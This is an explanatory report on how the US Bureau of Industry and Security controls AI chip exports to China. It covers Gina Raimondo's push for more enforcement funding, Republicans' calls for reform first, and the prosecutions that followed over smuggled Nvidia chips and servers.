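# Gina Raimondo's case for funding export control enforcement, and the evidence on AI chip smuggling

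## How the United States controls AI chip exports

Gina Raimondo was US Secretary of Commerce from 2021 until January 2025. She oversaw the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls and issues export licenses. These controls forbid companies to send certain goods or technology to certain countries or buyers without the government's permission. During her term they came to cover advanced AI chips, the processors powerful enough to train or run leading AI models. She argued publicly that BIS had too little money to enforce the controls.

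### The bureau and its two arms

BIS gets its powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers "dual-use" items, those with both civilian and military uses. Companies apply to BIS for a licence, which is the government's permission for a controlled export. An under secretary runs the bureau (Alan Estevez under Raimondo, Jeffrey Kessler since 2025), and an assistant secretary heads each of its two arms.

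Export Administration drafts the rules and handles licence applications, while Export Enforcement pursues violations. Export Enforcement's special agents investigate and make arrests, and its analysts check licence applications and intelligence for warning signs and choose which exports to inspect abroad. Kurland (2024), who was the arm's deputy head, told a Senate subcommittee in *Statement of Kevin J. Kurland* that agents can also inspect dual-use goods anywhere in the United States, detain shipments and order some of them back, and that the bureau can fine a company or bar it from exporting. Criminal charges go through the Justice Department. The arm also relies on export control officers, who are BIS officials posted overseas to check on exported goods. In April 2024 there were eleven, with two each in Beijing and Frankfurt and one each in Dubai, Helsinki, Hong Kong, Istanbul, New Delhi,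 Singapore and Taipei.

The analysts also propose most of the names on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign companies and organizations that may not receive controlled goods without a licence. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense and Energy approves each addition. According to Kurland, the list had nearly 800 Chinese parties in April 2024, more than 300 of them added since 2020.

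The bureau is small for its task. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS of rules issued in December 2024, said that "only a few hundred" people oversee trillions of dollars of exports. It concluded that much of the bureau's effect depends on how well exporting companies police themselves.

### From named companies to a cut line

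Before 2022, Washington mostly restricted chip technology for China one company at a time. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes a case that shows the weakness of this method. The first Trump administration had put the Chinese technology company Huawei on the Entity List. In November 2020, Huawei sold its Honor business to a consortium backed by the Chinese government and reportedly moved some research teams with it. BIS did not list Honor, which resumed working with American suppliers.

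On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring a licence to send anyone in China an AI chip above a set level of performance, often called a cut line. The Entity List stayed in force. BIS justified the new rule in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) by saying that China was using such chips to build weapons of mass destruction and other advanced military systems, to speed up military decisions, and to monitor its own citizens. The same package restricted the machines that make advanced chips, so that China could not produce the restricted chips itself.

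BIS sets the limit using a measure it now calls total processing performance, which is roughly the number of operations a chip can carry out each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The 2022 rule applied to chips that scored 4,800 or more and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or faster. Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, responded by selling the A800 and H800 in China, which had the same processing power but slower connections. BIS closed this loophole in rules published on 25 October 2023, which dropped the test of connection speed, so that a score of 4,800 was enough by itself. The rules also added a test of performance per unit of chip area to stop companies from dividing one powerful chip into several weaker ones.

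With a fixed threshold, officials don't have to know who every buyer in China really is, but engineers also know exactly what they may build. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored a little under 2,400 and had fast memory that suited it to running trained models. Nvidia could sell it without a licence until April 2025, when the second Trump administration began to require one. The government reversed course in July. According to the Congressional Research Service, BIS approved sales of the H20 and a comparable chip from Nvidia's rival AMD in August, on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds.

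### The rules from 2025 to November 2026

The H200 is a far stronger chip, scoring more than three times the threshold. Until January 2026, BIS reviewed applications to sell it to China under a "presumption of denial", meaning it refused them by default. President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy it. BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), dated 13 January, replaced the presumption with case-by-case review. Applicants must show that the sale will not take production capacity away from American customers and that the Chinese buyer screens its own customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips first. The text filed with the Federal Register also caps shipments to China and Macau at half the volume sold for use in the United States. A separate presidential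 proclamation put a 25% tariff on the chips, which the government collects when they enter the country for testing.

Kessler told Congress on 14 July 2026 that exports of the chips had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cited three people with knowledge of the matter who said he had pressed his staff to approve licences faster. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on 25 October, and on 17 November it said it had stopped shipping them. It gave no reason, but by then the Chinese government was holding back more of these chips than BIS was. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in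 Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large imports.

Policy toward the rest of the world changed just as often. On 15 January 2025, days before Raimondo left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted all countries into three tiers. Close partners needed no licence, most countries had a cap on the computing power they could import, and licence applications for China, Russia and North Korea faced a presumption of denial. Companies had until 15 May to comply. Two days before that deadline, the new administration said it would rescind the rule and told enforcement staff to ignore it (Bureau of Industry and Security, *News and Updates*, 2026). No general replacement followed for eighteen months, though in July 2026 BIS let the government of the United Arab Emirates and certain companies receive AI chips in the country without a licence.

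On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule, which takes effect while the public can still comment on it. The rule formally removes the AI Diffusion Rule and adds two licence requirements that bear on diversion. Diversion is the movement of controlled goods to a forbidden country or user, often through a permitted one, and smuggling is diversion done knowingly. Sellers now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is based in the United States and the seller files reports. They also need a licence to send the chips to a data centre in any country if they know it will rent out large amounts of computing power to companies based in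 Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

That second requirement narrows a long-standing exemption. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, traces the exemption to a January 2009 BIS opinion that renting out computing power was not an export. A Chinese company in Shanghai could therefore lawfully rent remote access to chips it could not lawfully buy. The new threshold is a combined score of 12 million, or about 760 H200s. Data centres already above it have 90 days to obtain a licence. The recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies are exempt.

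In its announcement, BIS described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

### One order, from sale to inspection

Suppose a server maker in California agrees to sell machines holding 1,000 H200s to a data-centre operator in Malaysia. The seller first checks whether the chips are above the cut line, which H200s are, and then where they are going and who is buying them. Before 19 November 2026, when the new rule took effect, an order like this generally needed no licence unless the buyer or its ultimate parent was based in China or another embargoed country. BIS might therefore never have reviewed the sale in advance, leaving the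 seller to recognise a front company. Diversion can first occur here, if the seller fails to do so. Industry sources told CSIS that Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, among others, had used networks of shell companies to deceive American suppliers of chipmaking equipment.

Under the November rule, the seller has to apply to BIS for a licence. Export Administration weighs the application against the policy for that chip and destination, other departments can give their views, and Export Enforcement's analysts look for damaging information about the buyer. BIS then either refuses the application or grants a licence, usually with conditions. A licence gives BIS a named recipient and a written promise about use, and BIS can later hold the parties to both. But a buyer can still lie on the form, and a few hundred people have to spot such lies among applications for every kind of controlled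 good.

US agents can stop AI servers at an American port, but many never pass through one because factories in Asia build them and ship them straight to the customer. A freight company can relabel the crates in a Malaysian warehouse and send them to Hong Kong, or the buyer can resell them to a nearby company with Chinese customers. US law forbids both if the goods end up with a prohibited user, because it covers re-exports between foreign countries and transfers within a country. But US agents cannot make arrests in Malaysia and need the local authorities to act.

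BIS can ask to see goods after they are exported. In an end-use check, US officials visit to confirm that the goods are where the buyer said they would be. Export control officers carry out most checks, and BIS sends teams from the United States to places that no officer covers. Axelrod (2023), who then led Export Enforcement, testified in *Statement of Matthew S. Axelrod* that BIS had done more than 1,500 checks in over 60 countries in a year, its most ever. That total covered all controlled goods, and much of the effort went into keeping parts out of Russia and Iran. Of the five countries that the November 2026 rule singles out, only Singapore had a resident officer in April 2024.

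A check also needs the host government's consent. China allowed none for more than two years before October 2022, when BIS set a deadline. If a government does not allow a requested check within 60 days, BIS may put the company on its Unverified List, which brings extra paperwork and ends some exemptions from licensing. After another 60 days, BIS can add the company to the Entity List. Axelrod credited the policy with more than 130 completed checks in China over the following year, with no obvious need for staff or money beyond the visits themselves. Even a successful check shows only where the servers were on the day of the visit. The owner can move them afterward, and BIS will not know unless someone tells it or an officer returns.

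### How BIS gets its money

BIS cannot pay for more officers by charging the companies it regulates, because the 2018 act forbids any fee for submitting or processing a licence application. It therefore depends on the money Congress appropriates each year. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) discusses the fee ban because the 25% tariff on the H200 may violate it.

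The American fiscal year runs from 1 October to 30 September and is named for the year in which it ends, so fiscal year 2024 began in October 2023. Well over a year before a fiscal year starts, BIS tells the Commerce Department how much money it wants. The department sets its own priorities and sends a proposal to the White House budget office, which usually trims it. The resulting figure for BIS appears in the president's budget, due in early February, and is called the request. The House and Senate appropriations committees then write their own bills, in which BIS competes for money with the rest of the Commerce Department, the Justice Department and NASA. The two chambers must agree on one text, and the president must sign it. The figure in that law is the enacted budget, which can be higher or lower than the request.

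Congress often misses the October deadline and passes a stopgap law that generally holds each agency to the previous year's rate of spending, which makes it hard to hire for anything new. Congress can also add money outside the yearly cycle. Axelrod said the export control officers in Finland and Taiwan and an analyst in Canada were due partly to a 2022 emergency law for Ukraine. A commerce secretary who thinks the bureau is short of money has to persuade the administration to request more and then persuade Congress to grant it.

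## Raimondo's case for more money, and the case for reform first

Raimondo began pressing Congress for more money in the spring of 2023, after the administration requested $222.4 million for BIS for fiscal year 2024. At a Senate appropriations hearing in April, she said the increase would let BIS step up enforcement. In *Funding the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2023), Samuel Hammond, an economist at the non-profit Lincoln Network, asked a House subcommittee to grant the full sum. But some senators were more interested in how BIS was using its existing powers. WTTL's *China Cloud Under Scrutiny* describes her exchange with Republican Bill Hagerty, who, along with eight colleagues, wanted her to act against Chinese cloud companies such as Alibaba Cloud. She replied that she had put more than 200 Chinese companies on the Entity List and would "not hesitate" to add others.

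By 16 May she was also defending the bureau against cuts. In written testimony to the full Appropriations Committee, *Statement of Gina M. Raimondo* (2023), she warned that a return to fiscal year 2022 spending levels, or a 22% cut, would reduce BIS's enforcement of controls on China. To show that BIS acted on violations, she cited a new joint strike force with the Justice Department and a $300 million penalty on an American company for selling to Huawei without a licence. But the only sums she itemised for BIS had little to do with smuggling: $36 million for an office that guards against risky foreign technology inside the United States and $3 million for reviewing foreign investments.

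### The Huawei phone

In late August 2023, while Raimondo was visiting China, Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a Chinese-made 7-nanometre processor. Smaller numbers refer to more advanced generations of chip technology. Lim (2023), in *Why U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo is calling Huawei's new phone*, put the processor a few generations behind the best chips from Taiwan and South Korea. It still surprised national security experts, who had believed American restrictions left China without the tools to make it, according to the Washington Examiner's *'Upset' Raimondo reassures Congress that China cannot build advanced chips 'at scale'*. SMIC, which also makes Huawei's AI chips, manufactured the processor.

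At a House Science Committee hearing on 19 September, Republican Darrell Issa told Raimondo that Huawei had "bushwhacked" her. She said she was "upset" by Huawei's phone but had no evidence that China could make 7-nanometre chips "at scale". She said "BIS needs more funding" for enforcement agents and technical experts. She also warned that a government shutdown, then less than two weeks away unless Congress acted, would be "crushing" for enforcement. Export Compliance Daily's *Raimondo Says BIS Needs More Funding, Will Publish Chips Act Guardrails Soon* reported that the enforcement office had recently hired 16 special agents, six intelligence analysts and two export control officers.

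On 4 October she told the Senate Commerce Committee that reports of the chip were "incredibly disturbing". She said "we need different tools" and "additional resources around enforcement". Neither of the tools she meant would have given BIS more agents. The Standard's *US seeks tighter clamp after Huawei jolt* identifies them as a stalled bill to widen her department's authority over technology transactions that threaten national security, and Senator Maria Cantwell's alternative plan for reducing risks in the technology supply chain.

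The phone did not clearly support the case for a bigger budget. SMIC made the processor in China, so nobody had to smuggle it in. More investigators might have helped establish whether SMIC had used American equipment or software illegally. But if BIS had allowed SMIC to buy what it needed, the fault lay in the rules and licences. On 11 December Raimondo promised the "strongest action possible", as Xie (2023) reported in *US Commerce Secretary Vows 'Strongest Action' on Huawei Chip Issue*. By then House Republicans had made SMIC part of their case against her.

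### The Reagan forum

On 1 December 2023 Raimondo told Politico (2023) that she wanted "a more muscular BIS". She said she would first seek agreement on a strategy, including from Congress, and "then, later," put in "a big budget ask". She confirmed that she would eventually ask for far more than BIS's budget at the time, just over $200 million, but would not give a figure.

The next day she made the argument at the Reagan National Defense Forum, an annual gathering of government and defence industry leaders in California. She was the first commerce secretary to attend, according to Defense News. Breaking Defense's *'Game on'* quotes her as saying that AI chips and supercomputing in the wrong hands are "as deadly as any weapon that we could provide". She told Defense News that the Chinese military would want the most powerful chips to run and train AI models, and that denying it the chips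 would deny it the models. The United States was a couple of years ahead, and she wanted to keep it there.

In remarks reported by The Washington Times (2023), Raimondo said the United States had to tighten and enforce its controls every day to keep its lead, because Chinese officials woke up every day looking for "an end-run around our export controls." Country-wide controls were meant to keep BIS from playing "whack-a-mole" with newly created companies. But she told Defense News that China was better at evasion than any other adversary.

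Raimondo said BIS was doing this work with the same number of people and budget as a decade earlier, despite receiving twice as many licence requests. The budget had in fact grown. Members of both parties kept calling to ask why she was not controlling more. She agreed with them, and thought Congress should therefore provide the money: "If we're serious, let's go fund this operation like it needs to be funded."

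Reporters quote Raimondo's best-known comparison differently. The Washington Times quotes her as saying that $200 million is the cost of "two fighter jets". Breaking Defense, Martin (2023) in *'We cannot let China get these chips'*, and a later Bloomberg story all have "a few fighter jets", so "a few" is probably right. Both versions are roughly accurate. A Washington Examiner headline that September priced a missing F-35 stealth jet at $80 million, and at that price BIS's $200 million budget would buy two and a half.

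The doubling of licence requests shows that BIS's licensing staff were busier, but smugglers don't apply for licences, and clearing the backlog wouldn't give BIS the staff to inspect warehouses in countries such as Malaysia. Two former defence officials gave better support for Raimondo's general claim of a staff shortage. They told Defense News that the Commerce Department sometimes brought in Pentagon experts because it lacked its own.

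She also named problems that a larger budget would not solve. She said that denying American companies revenue achieves little if China can buy the same technology from Germany, the Netherlands, Japan or South Korea. She warned Nvidia that if it redesigned a chip around the control threshold in a way that enabled China to do AI, she would "control it the very next day". Doing that depended more on a decision than on money, and BIS did not require a licence for Nvidia's H20 until April 2025, after she had left office.

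### "Not a matter of money, but political will"

Three senior House Republicans answered her on 5 December. Mike Gallagher chaired the select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, Michael McCaul chaired the Foreign Affairs Committee, and Elise Stefanik chaired the House Republican Conference. In a joint statement, *Gallagher, Stefanik, McCaul call on Commerce to strengthen export controls* (2023), they said the Commerce Department had to make reforms before they would agree to work with her on more money. They listed three steps BIS could already take: revoke licences for sales to Huawei, add subsidiaries of the genetics company BGI and the server maker Inspur to the Entity List, and cut SMIC off from American technology. They said these steps were not "a matter of money, but political will".

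McCaul's committee published its evidence two days later. The slightly revised text (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2024) reports that BIS approved licences worth $60 billion for Huawei and $40 billion for SMIC between November 2020 and April 2021, although both were on the Entity List. In the first three months of 2022, BIS approved more than $23 billion worth for listed Chinese companies and denied only 8% of applications. These sums are the most that exporters could ship, and actual sales may have been much lower. The first period also began under President Trump. But BIS had reviewed and approved these applications, so a shortage of agents cannot explain the approvals.

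The example of the subsidiaries also holds up well. BIS usually lists one named company, so the company's affiliates can keep buying. After BIS listed part of SenseTime, a Chinese company that sells AI surveillance equipment, SenseTime told investors that the listing had caused no material harm. The committee wanted BIS to list whole corporate groups, or at least copy the Treasury Department's rule, which extends sanctions on a company to any business in which it owns at least half. Estevez, who ran BIS at the time, told The Wire China in *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work* that he had considered such a rule and seen "some logic to it". He decided against it because some affiliates were harmless and cutting them off would cost American and allied companies sales. He preferred to have BIS investigate and choose which parts of a group to list. A larger budget would not have changed that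 decision, although his method needs more analysts than a blanket rule would.

The House committee attributed BIS's leniency partly to how the government settles licence disputes. When the departments of Commerce, Defense, State and Energy disagree on an application, it goes to the Operating Committee. A BIS official chairs this group and can usually decide against the majority, and a department that objects has five days to appeal. In fiscal year 2019 the group made 179 decisions without agreement, 23 of them against the majority view. The House committee wanted the group to decide by majority vote instead. The change would directly affect few cases, since less than 1% of the 41,000 applications BIS processed in fiscal year 2021 reached the group. But the other departments may let many applications pass without objecting because they expect to be overruled.

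Former officials had already argued at a House hearing in May 2023 that BIS's main problem was its attitude to business. Nazak Nikakhtar, a former acting head of BIS, called for "a complete culture shift on the licensing side". Steve Coonen, formerly of the Pentagon, said BIS took a "business-first view of applications". According to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs More Resources, 'Culture Shift,' House Subcommittee Hears*, Nikakhtar thought the bureau's enforcement officials took a harder line than its licensing officials. So she was criticising a different part of BIS from the one Raimondo most wanted to fund. The reformers were mainly worried about exports that BIS allowed. Revoking licences, even all of Huawei's, would not necessarily help BIS catch front companies or stop the forbidden exports that concerned Raimondo when she spoke of evasion.

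The House committee also criticised enforcement, pointing to the same $300 million penalty that Raimondo had cited with pride. BIS imposed it in April 2023 on Seagate, a hard drive maker. Seagate had said in September 2020 that it was still selling to Huawei and did not think it needed a licence. It sold Huawei goods worth more than $1 billion and could pay the penalty over five years. The committee feared that other companies would see such penalties as worth risking. More investigators might have sped up the case, but BIS officials chose the size of the fine.

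The committee also proposed that Congress lower the standard for criminal prosecution, because the requirement to prove that a violation was wilful appeared "nearly insurmountable". The law firm Baker McKenzie questioned this in *House Committee Chairman Issues Report on Problems and Recommendations for BIS*, pointing out that the Justice Department regularly wins convictions for export control violations.

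The committee found that American officials made an average of 55 end-use checks a year in China between 2016 and 2021, equal to less than 1.5% of the roughly 4,000 active licences. The December text had said less than 0.01%. Extra officers would have helped only a little, because a 2004 agreement let China refuse checks and gave the United States only 180 days after a shipment to request one. Some checks took place more than 100 days after the request.

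McCaul did accept part of Raimondo's argument. In *McCaul Releases 90-Day Review Report of Commerce Department's BIS* (2023), his office said that BIS "is understaffed and lacks resources to conduct oversight". His committee's staff described outdated computer systems and quoted a former official who said that only one BIS employee had been proficient in Mandarin during their time there. The staff also said the administration's request for fiscal year 2024 was too small. They wanted Congress to lift the 2018 act's ban on licence fees so that BIS could charge for certain licences and spend the money on enforcement. But they thought BIS had used its money badly. Congress had given it $22.1 million for extra work caused by the war in Ukraine, and the staff had seen no improvement in its language skills or technical expertise.

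Both sides therefore agreed that BIS lacked people and modern systems, but they disagreed about whether funding or reform should come first. The Republicans had a tactical reason to withhold funding, since it was one of the few things Raimondo needed from them. However, waiting would also delay some of their own demands, which required staff. BIS cannot list a military supplier's subsidiaries until someone has identified them, and the committee wanted BIS to buy commercial databases for that purpose.

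### How big the "big budget ask" was

Kevin Wolf, a former senior BIS official, had offered the largest figure at the May 2023 hearing. He said BIS needed "at least a doubling" of its budget, and perhaps four times its resources. He wanted more data analysts, many more people to follow up leads, and an office to measure whether the controls worked. He said BIS had no such office and made many decisions on "gut and anecdote and partial data". Wolf and Nikakhtar were both by then lawyers who advised companies on export controls, so their disagreement was not simply between industry and its critics.

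Democratic senators Sherrod Brown, Robert Menendez, Mark Warner and Jack Reed took up Raimondo's appeal on 6 February 2024 in a letter to President Biden, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2024). They quoted her Reagan forum remarks and asked for a "significant increase" for BIS in his fiscal year 2025 request, without naming a sum. They wanted better technology for finding smuggling networks, more technical experts, and a way to judge the effects of controls before and after BIS imposed them. The senators were right to start with the White House, because Congress had not yet received any request on the scale Raimondo had promised.

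On 15 May 2024, Raimondo asked a Senate appropriations subcommittee for $223 million for BIS (*Statement of Gina M. Raimondo*, 2024). The money would expand enforcement, help BIS identify sensitive technologies and test whether existing controls worked, and pay for more regional experts to work with allies. She also listed $8.9 million for BIS to collect reports from AI developers and cloud companies. The total was only about $600,000 more than the previous year's request, which McCaul's staff had already called inadequate, and far below the doubling Wolf had proposed.

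Timing explains some of this, since most of the fiscal year 2025 request was probably settled before she spoke at the forum. But the administration never asked Congress in that budget for the kind of increase she argued for. Even if Congress had granted the full request, BIS's budget would have been less than the price of three F-35s.

Republicans had not changed their minds by the end of her term. John Moolenaar, Gallagher's successor as committee chairman, wrote to her to complain of loopholes in the December 2024 chip rules, and suggested that the semiconductor industry had too much influence over BIS (*Moolenaar Urges Raimondo to Close Dangerous Loopholes in New Export Control Rules*, 2024).

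### "A fool's errand"

Later that month Raimondo seemed to undercut her own case. "Trying to hold China back is a fool's errand," she told Ward and Fitch (2024), in *Raimondo: U.S. Needs to Invest to Win Chip Race*. She said the CHIPS and Science Act, which put $53 billion into American chip manufacturing and research, "matters more than export controls". In a passage that SemiWiki reposted, Ward and Fitch added that she still thought keeping sensitive technology from Beijing was important, but saw the controls as little more than "speed bumps".

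Estevez had to explain the remark at a CSIS event on 14 January 2025. According to the transcript, *Reflecting on the Commerce Department's Role in Protecting Critical Technology*, he said she had meant that investment at home was critical, "not that what we're doing in BIS is worthless". He added, "There's no stronger advocate for resourcing BIS than Gina Raimondo." Estevez worked for her and had asked for more money himself in his opening speech, so he had reason to interpret her remark generously. But his own view of controls was similar to hers. He called them "a hurdle, a bump in the path" and said they would not stop China from developing AI models.

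His reading makes sense for the budget question. Controls that only delay China still need enforcement, because a buyer who can easily get smuggled chips isn't delayed. Raimondo could also rank the CHIPS Act above export controls and still think that BIS needed more than $200 million a year. But her description of the goal changed. In December 2023 she said of China, "We cannot let them catch up." A year later she was describing the controls as a way to gain time. That is a weaker reason to fund enforcement, and its strength depends on how much time the controls gain.

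In his 2026 interview with The Wire China, Estevez said that he and Raimondo both believed there was "a time limit on how good these controls are going to be", and that BIS should keep them until China could make equally good chips. He thought that roughly 175 federal agents were too few to stop the smuggling of chips made outside the United States. More officers in China would not solve this, he said, because BIS has to stop the chips before they get there. But he doubted that smuggling could supply China with as many chips as it needs.

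## What the strike force and the smuggling cases show

On 16 May 2023, Raimondo cited the Disruptive Technology Strike Force to the Senate as proof that BIS acted on violations. The force announced its first five prosecutions the same day. Neither those cases nor the nine that followed in its first year involved AI chips. Prosecutors won their first conviction for smuggling AI chips in late 2025, most of a year after she left office.

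### The Disruptive Technology Strike Force

The Justice and Commerce departments launched the strike force on 16 February 2023 to keep advanced technology from countries such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The head of the Justice Department's National Security Division led it with Axelrod, the head of enforcement at BIS. According to the Department of Justice's *Justice and Commerce Departments Announce Creation of Disruptive Technology Strike Force*, it also included the FBI, Homeland Security Investigations and 14 US Attorneys' offices, which prosecute federal crimes. It began with local teams in 12 metropolitan areas, and within a year it added three more areas and a Pentagon investigative service.

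A case can start with intelligence about a foreign buyer or a suspicious pattern in trade data. Agents then look for evidence that a court will accept, such as messages, bank transfers and false shipping papers. Prosecutors from the local US Attorney's office and the National Security Division decide what to charge. They can file a criminal complaint, which rests on an agent's sworn statement and allows a quick arrest, or ask a grand jury for an indictment. The law firm Steptoe found that only two of the first five cases included charges under the Export Control Reform Act, while the others relied on offences such as smuggling, fraud and theft of trade secrets. BIS can move faster than the courts by issuing a temporary denial order, which cuts a company off from controlled American goods. It issued such orders against 29 companies and other parties in the force's first year.

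The Department of Justice's *FACT SHEET* (2024) counts 14 cases that year, of which seven involved technology for Russia, four for China and three for Iran. In three of the China cases, prosecutors accused former employees of American companies of stealing trade secrets, including Apple's work on self-driving cars. The fourth involved accelerometers, which are sensors used in aerospace and military systems. Even this total overstates what the strike force achieved, because Steptoe says the first five cases generally came from investigations already under way.

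People may have been smuggling AI chips in 2023 despite the lack of cases. BIS had controlled the chips only since October 2022, and investigations can take years. The deputy attorney general had called AI the strike force's top priority, but half the cases concerned Russia, which was at war in Ukraine, and the same small group of BIS agents had to work on both Russia and AI.

It is unclear whether the force still operates. The Justice Department has archived the fact sheet, as it does with many old pages, and did not mention the force when it announced the main AI chip cases in 2025 and 2026. BIS still investigated all of those cases with some of the force's other members, so the cooperation continued even if the force changed.

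### The Supermicro servers

The largest American case concerns Supermicro, a California server maker. In March 2026 prosecutors charged its co-founder Wally Liaw, its Taiwan office's general manager Steven Chang, and a broker named Willy Sun with conspiring to divert AI servers to China. They did not charge Supermicro, and the indictment does not name it.

The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the alleged scheme. Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They directed executives at a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers as if for the company's own use. The defendants and the executives prepared false records to get the orders past Supermicro's compliance staff. Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them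 to Taiwan, and from there they went to Company-1. A logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China.

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth went to China in a few weeks between late April and mid-May 2025, but they give no figure for the rest of the two years. They may believe that most of the other servers went there too. News reports often treat the full $2.5 billion as the amount smuggled, though prosecutors have not given a total.

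To hide the missing servers, the defendants allegedly set up thousands of non-working dummy servers in rented warehouses. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) says Supermicro's auditors recorded 2,107 servers in August 2025. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing for a Commerce Department inspection in December, using a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers and put them on the dummies. According to EconoTimes, Sun then answered the inspectors' questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm.

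BIS carried out an end-use check in this case, but about seven months after the $510 million worth of servers had allegedly gone. With more officers, BIS might have checked sooner. The officers would also have had to test the machines, perhaps by switching on a few, because counting boxes and reading serial numbers would not have exposed the dummies.

AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reported that Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice. His plea agreement requires him to testify if prosecutors ask. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang is still at large, so the charges against them remain unproven.

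### Other prosecutions

The first conviction came from Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation based in Houston. Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, using false shipping papers and more than $50 million sent from China. The Wire China reported that Hsu's plea describes an order of more than 7,000 chips from the computer maker Lenovo.

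Prosecutors charged two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, who have pleaded not guilty. Gong's workers in American warehouses allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company, "SANDKYAN". Yuan allegedly helped devise a story to get chips released after federal agents had detained them. Because these chips passed through the United States, agents could stop some of them. They seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash.

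The Justice Department announced the operation on 8 December 2025, the same day President Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200. The Houston prosecutor had just said that whoever controlled such chips would "control the future". Hsu's exports were still crimes because he had no licence, but the government was now prepared to license sales of the H200, one of the two models he had smuggled.

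In Florida, prosecutors accused four people of using Janford Realtor, a company that never took part in a property deal, to buy chips for China. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) alleges that they sent 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips through Malaysia and Thailand between October 2024 and January 2025. Agents stopped two more shipments, one of 50 H200s and one of ten supercomputers containing H100s. Prosecutors charged all four with conspiracy, export violations, smuggling and conspiracy to launder money.

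Los Angeles prosecutors brought the most recent large case. On 1 October 2026 agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a technology company, on charges of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026) says he used false paperwork and shipped through third countries. *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* (Uko, 2026) identifies those countries as Malaysia and Singapore. According to EconoTimes, exports to either country did not require a licence at the time, so the paperwork looked valid when the servers left. The November 2026 rule on high-risk countries covers both.

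Smaller cases follow similar routes. In August 2025, Los Angeles prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals with sending chips through Malaysia (Department of Justice (2025)). The Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes a plan to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips from a California company and send them through Thailand. Penalties can be light, even though conspiring to violate the Export Control Reform Act carries up to 20 years in prison. *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (Clough (2026)) reports that a California court sentenced one defendant to a year and a day for conspiring to export AI chips.

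Taiwan has also begun prosecuting chip smuggling cases. In August 2026 its prosecutors charged nine people over 130 servers containing Nvidia's advanced B300 chips, and described a senior Nvidia manager based in Taiwan as the "central figure". China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) called the case the first known indictment of an Nvidia worker over illegal exports. EconoTimes reported that 74 of the servers allegedly reached China.

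### Fines on companies

BIS has imposed its largest civil penalties on established companies, and the best-known ones did not involve AI chips. BIS fined Seagate $300 million in April 2023 over hard drives. In July 2025 Cadence, which makes chip-design software, agreed to pay BIS $95 million and also reached a plea agreement. In February 2026 BIS fined Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking machines, $252 million for sending equipment to China through a Korean subsidiary. Fortune (2026) put penalties and forfeitures over semiconductor technology for China at nearly $420 million in the year to May 2026.

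Applied Materials was fined exactly twice the $126 million value of the equipment, whereas Seagate was fined less than a third of its sales to Huawei. Two cases are not enough to establish a policy, but CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) also found that penalties were rising, while government training and outreach for exporters had slowed. BIS needs staff to train exporters, but it can demand a larger fine without hiring anyone.

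Large fines do little to deter smugglers. The prosecutor in the Houston case said that Hao Global "had virtually no assets or resources" (KEDT, 2025). Fines can still make manufacturers more careful about their customers, which matters because the seller may be the only American company that deals with the buyer.

### Nvidia's account

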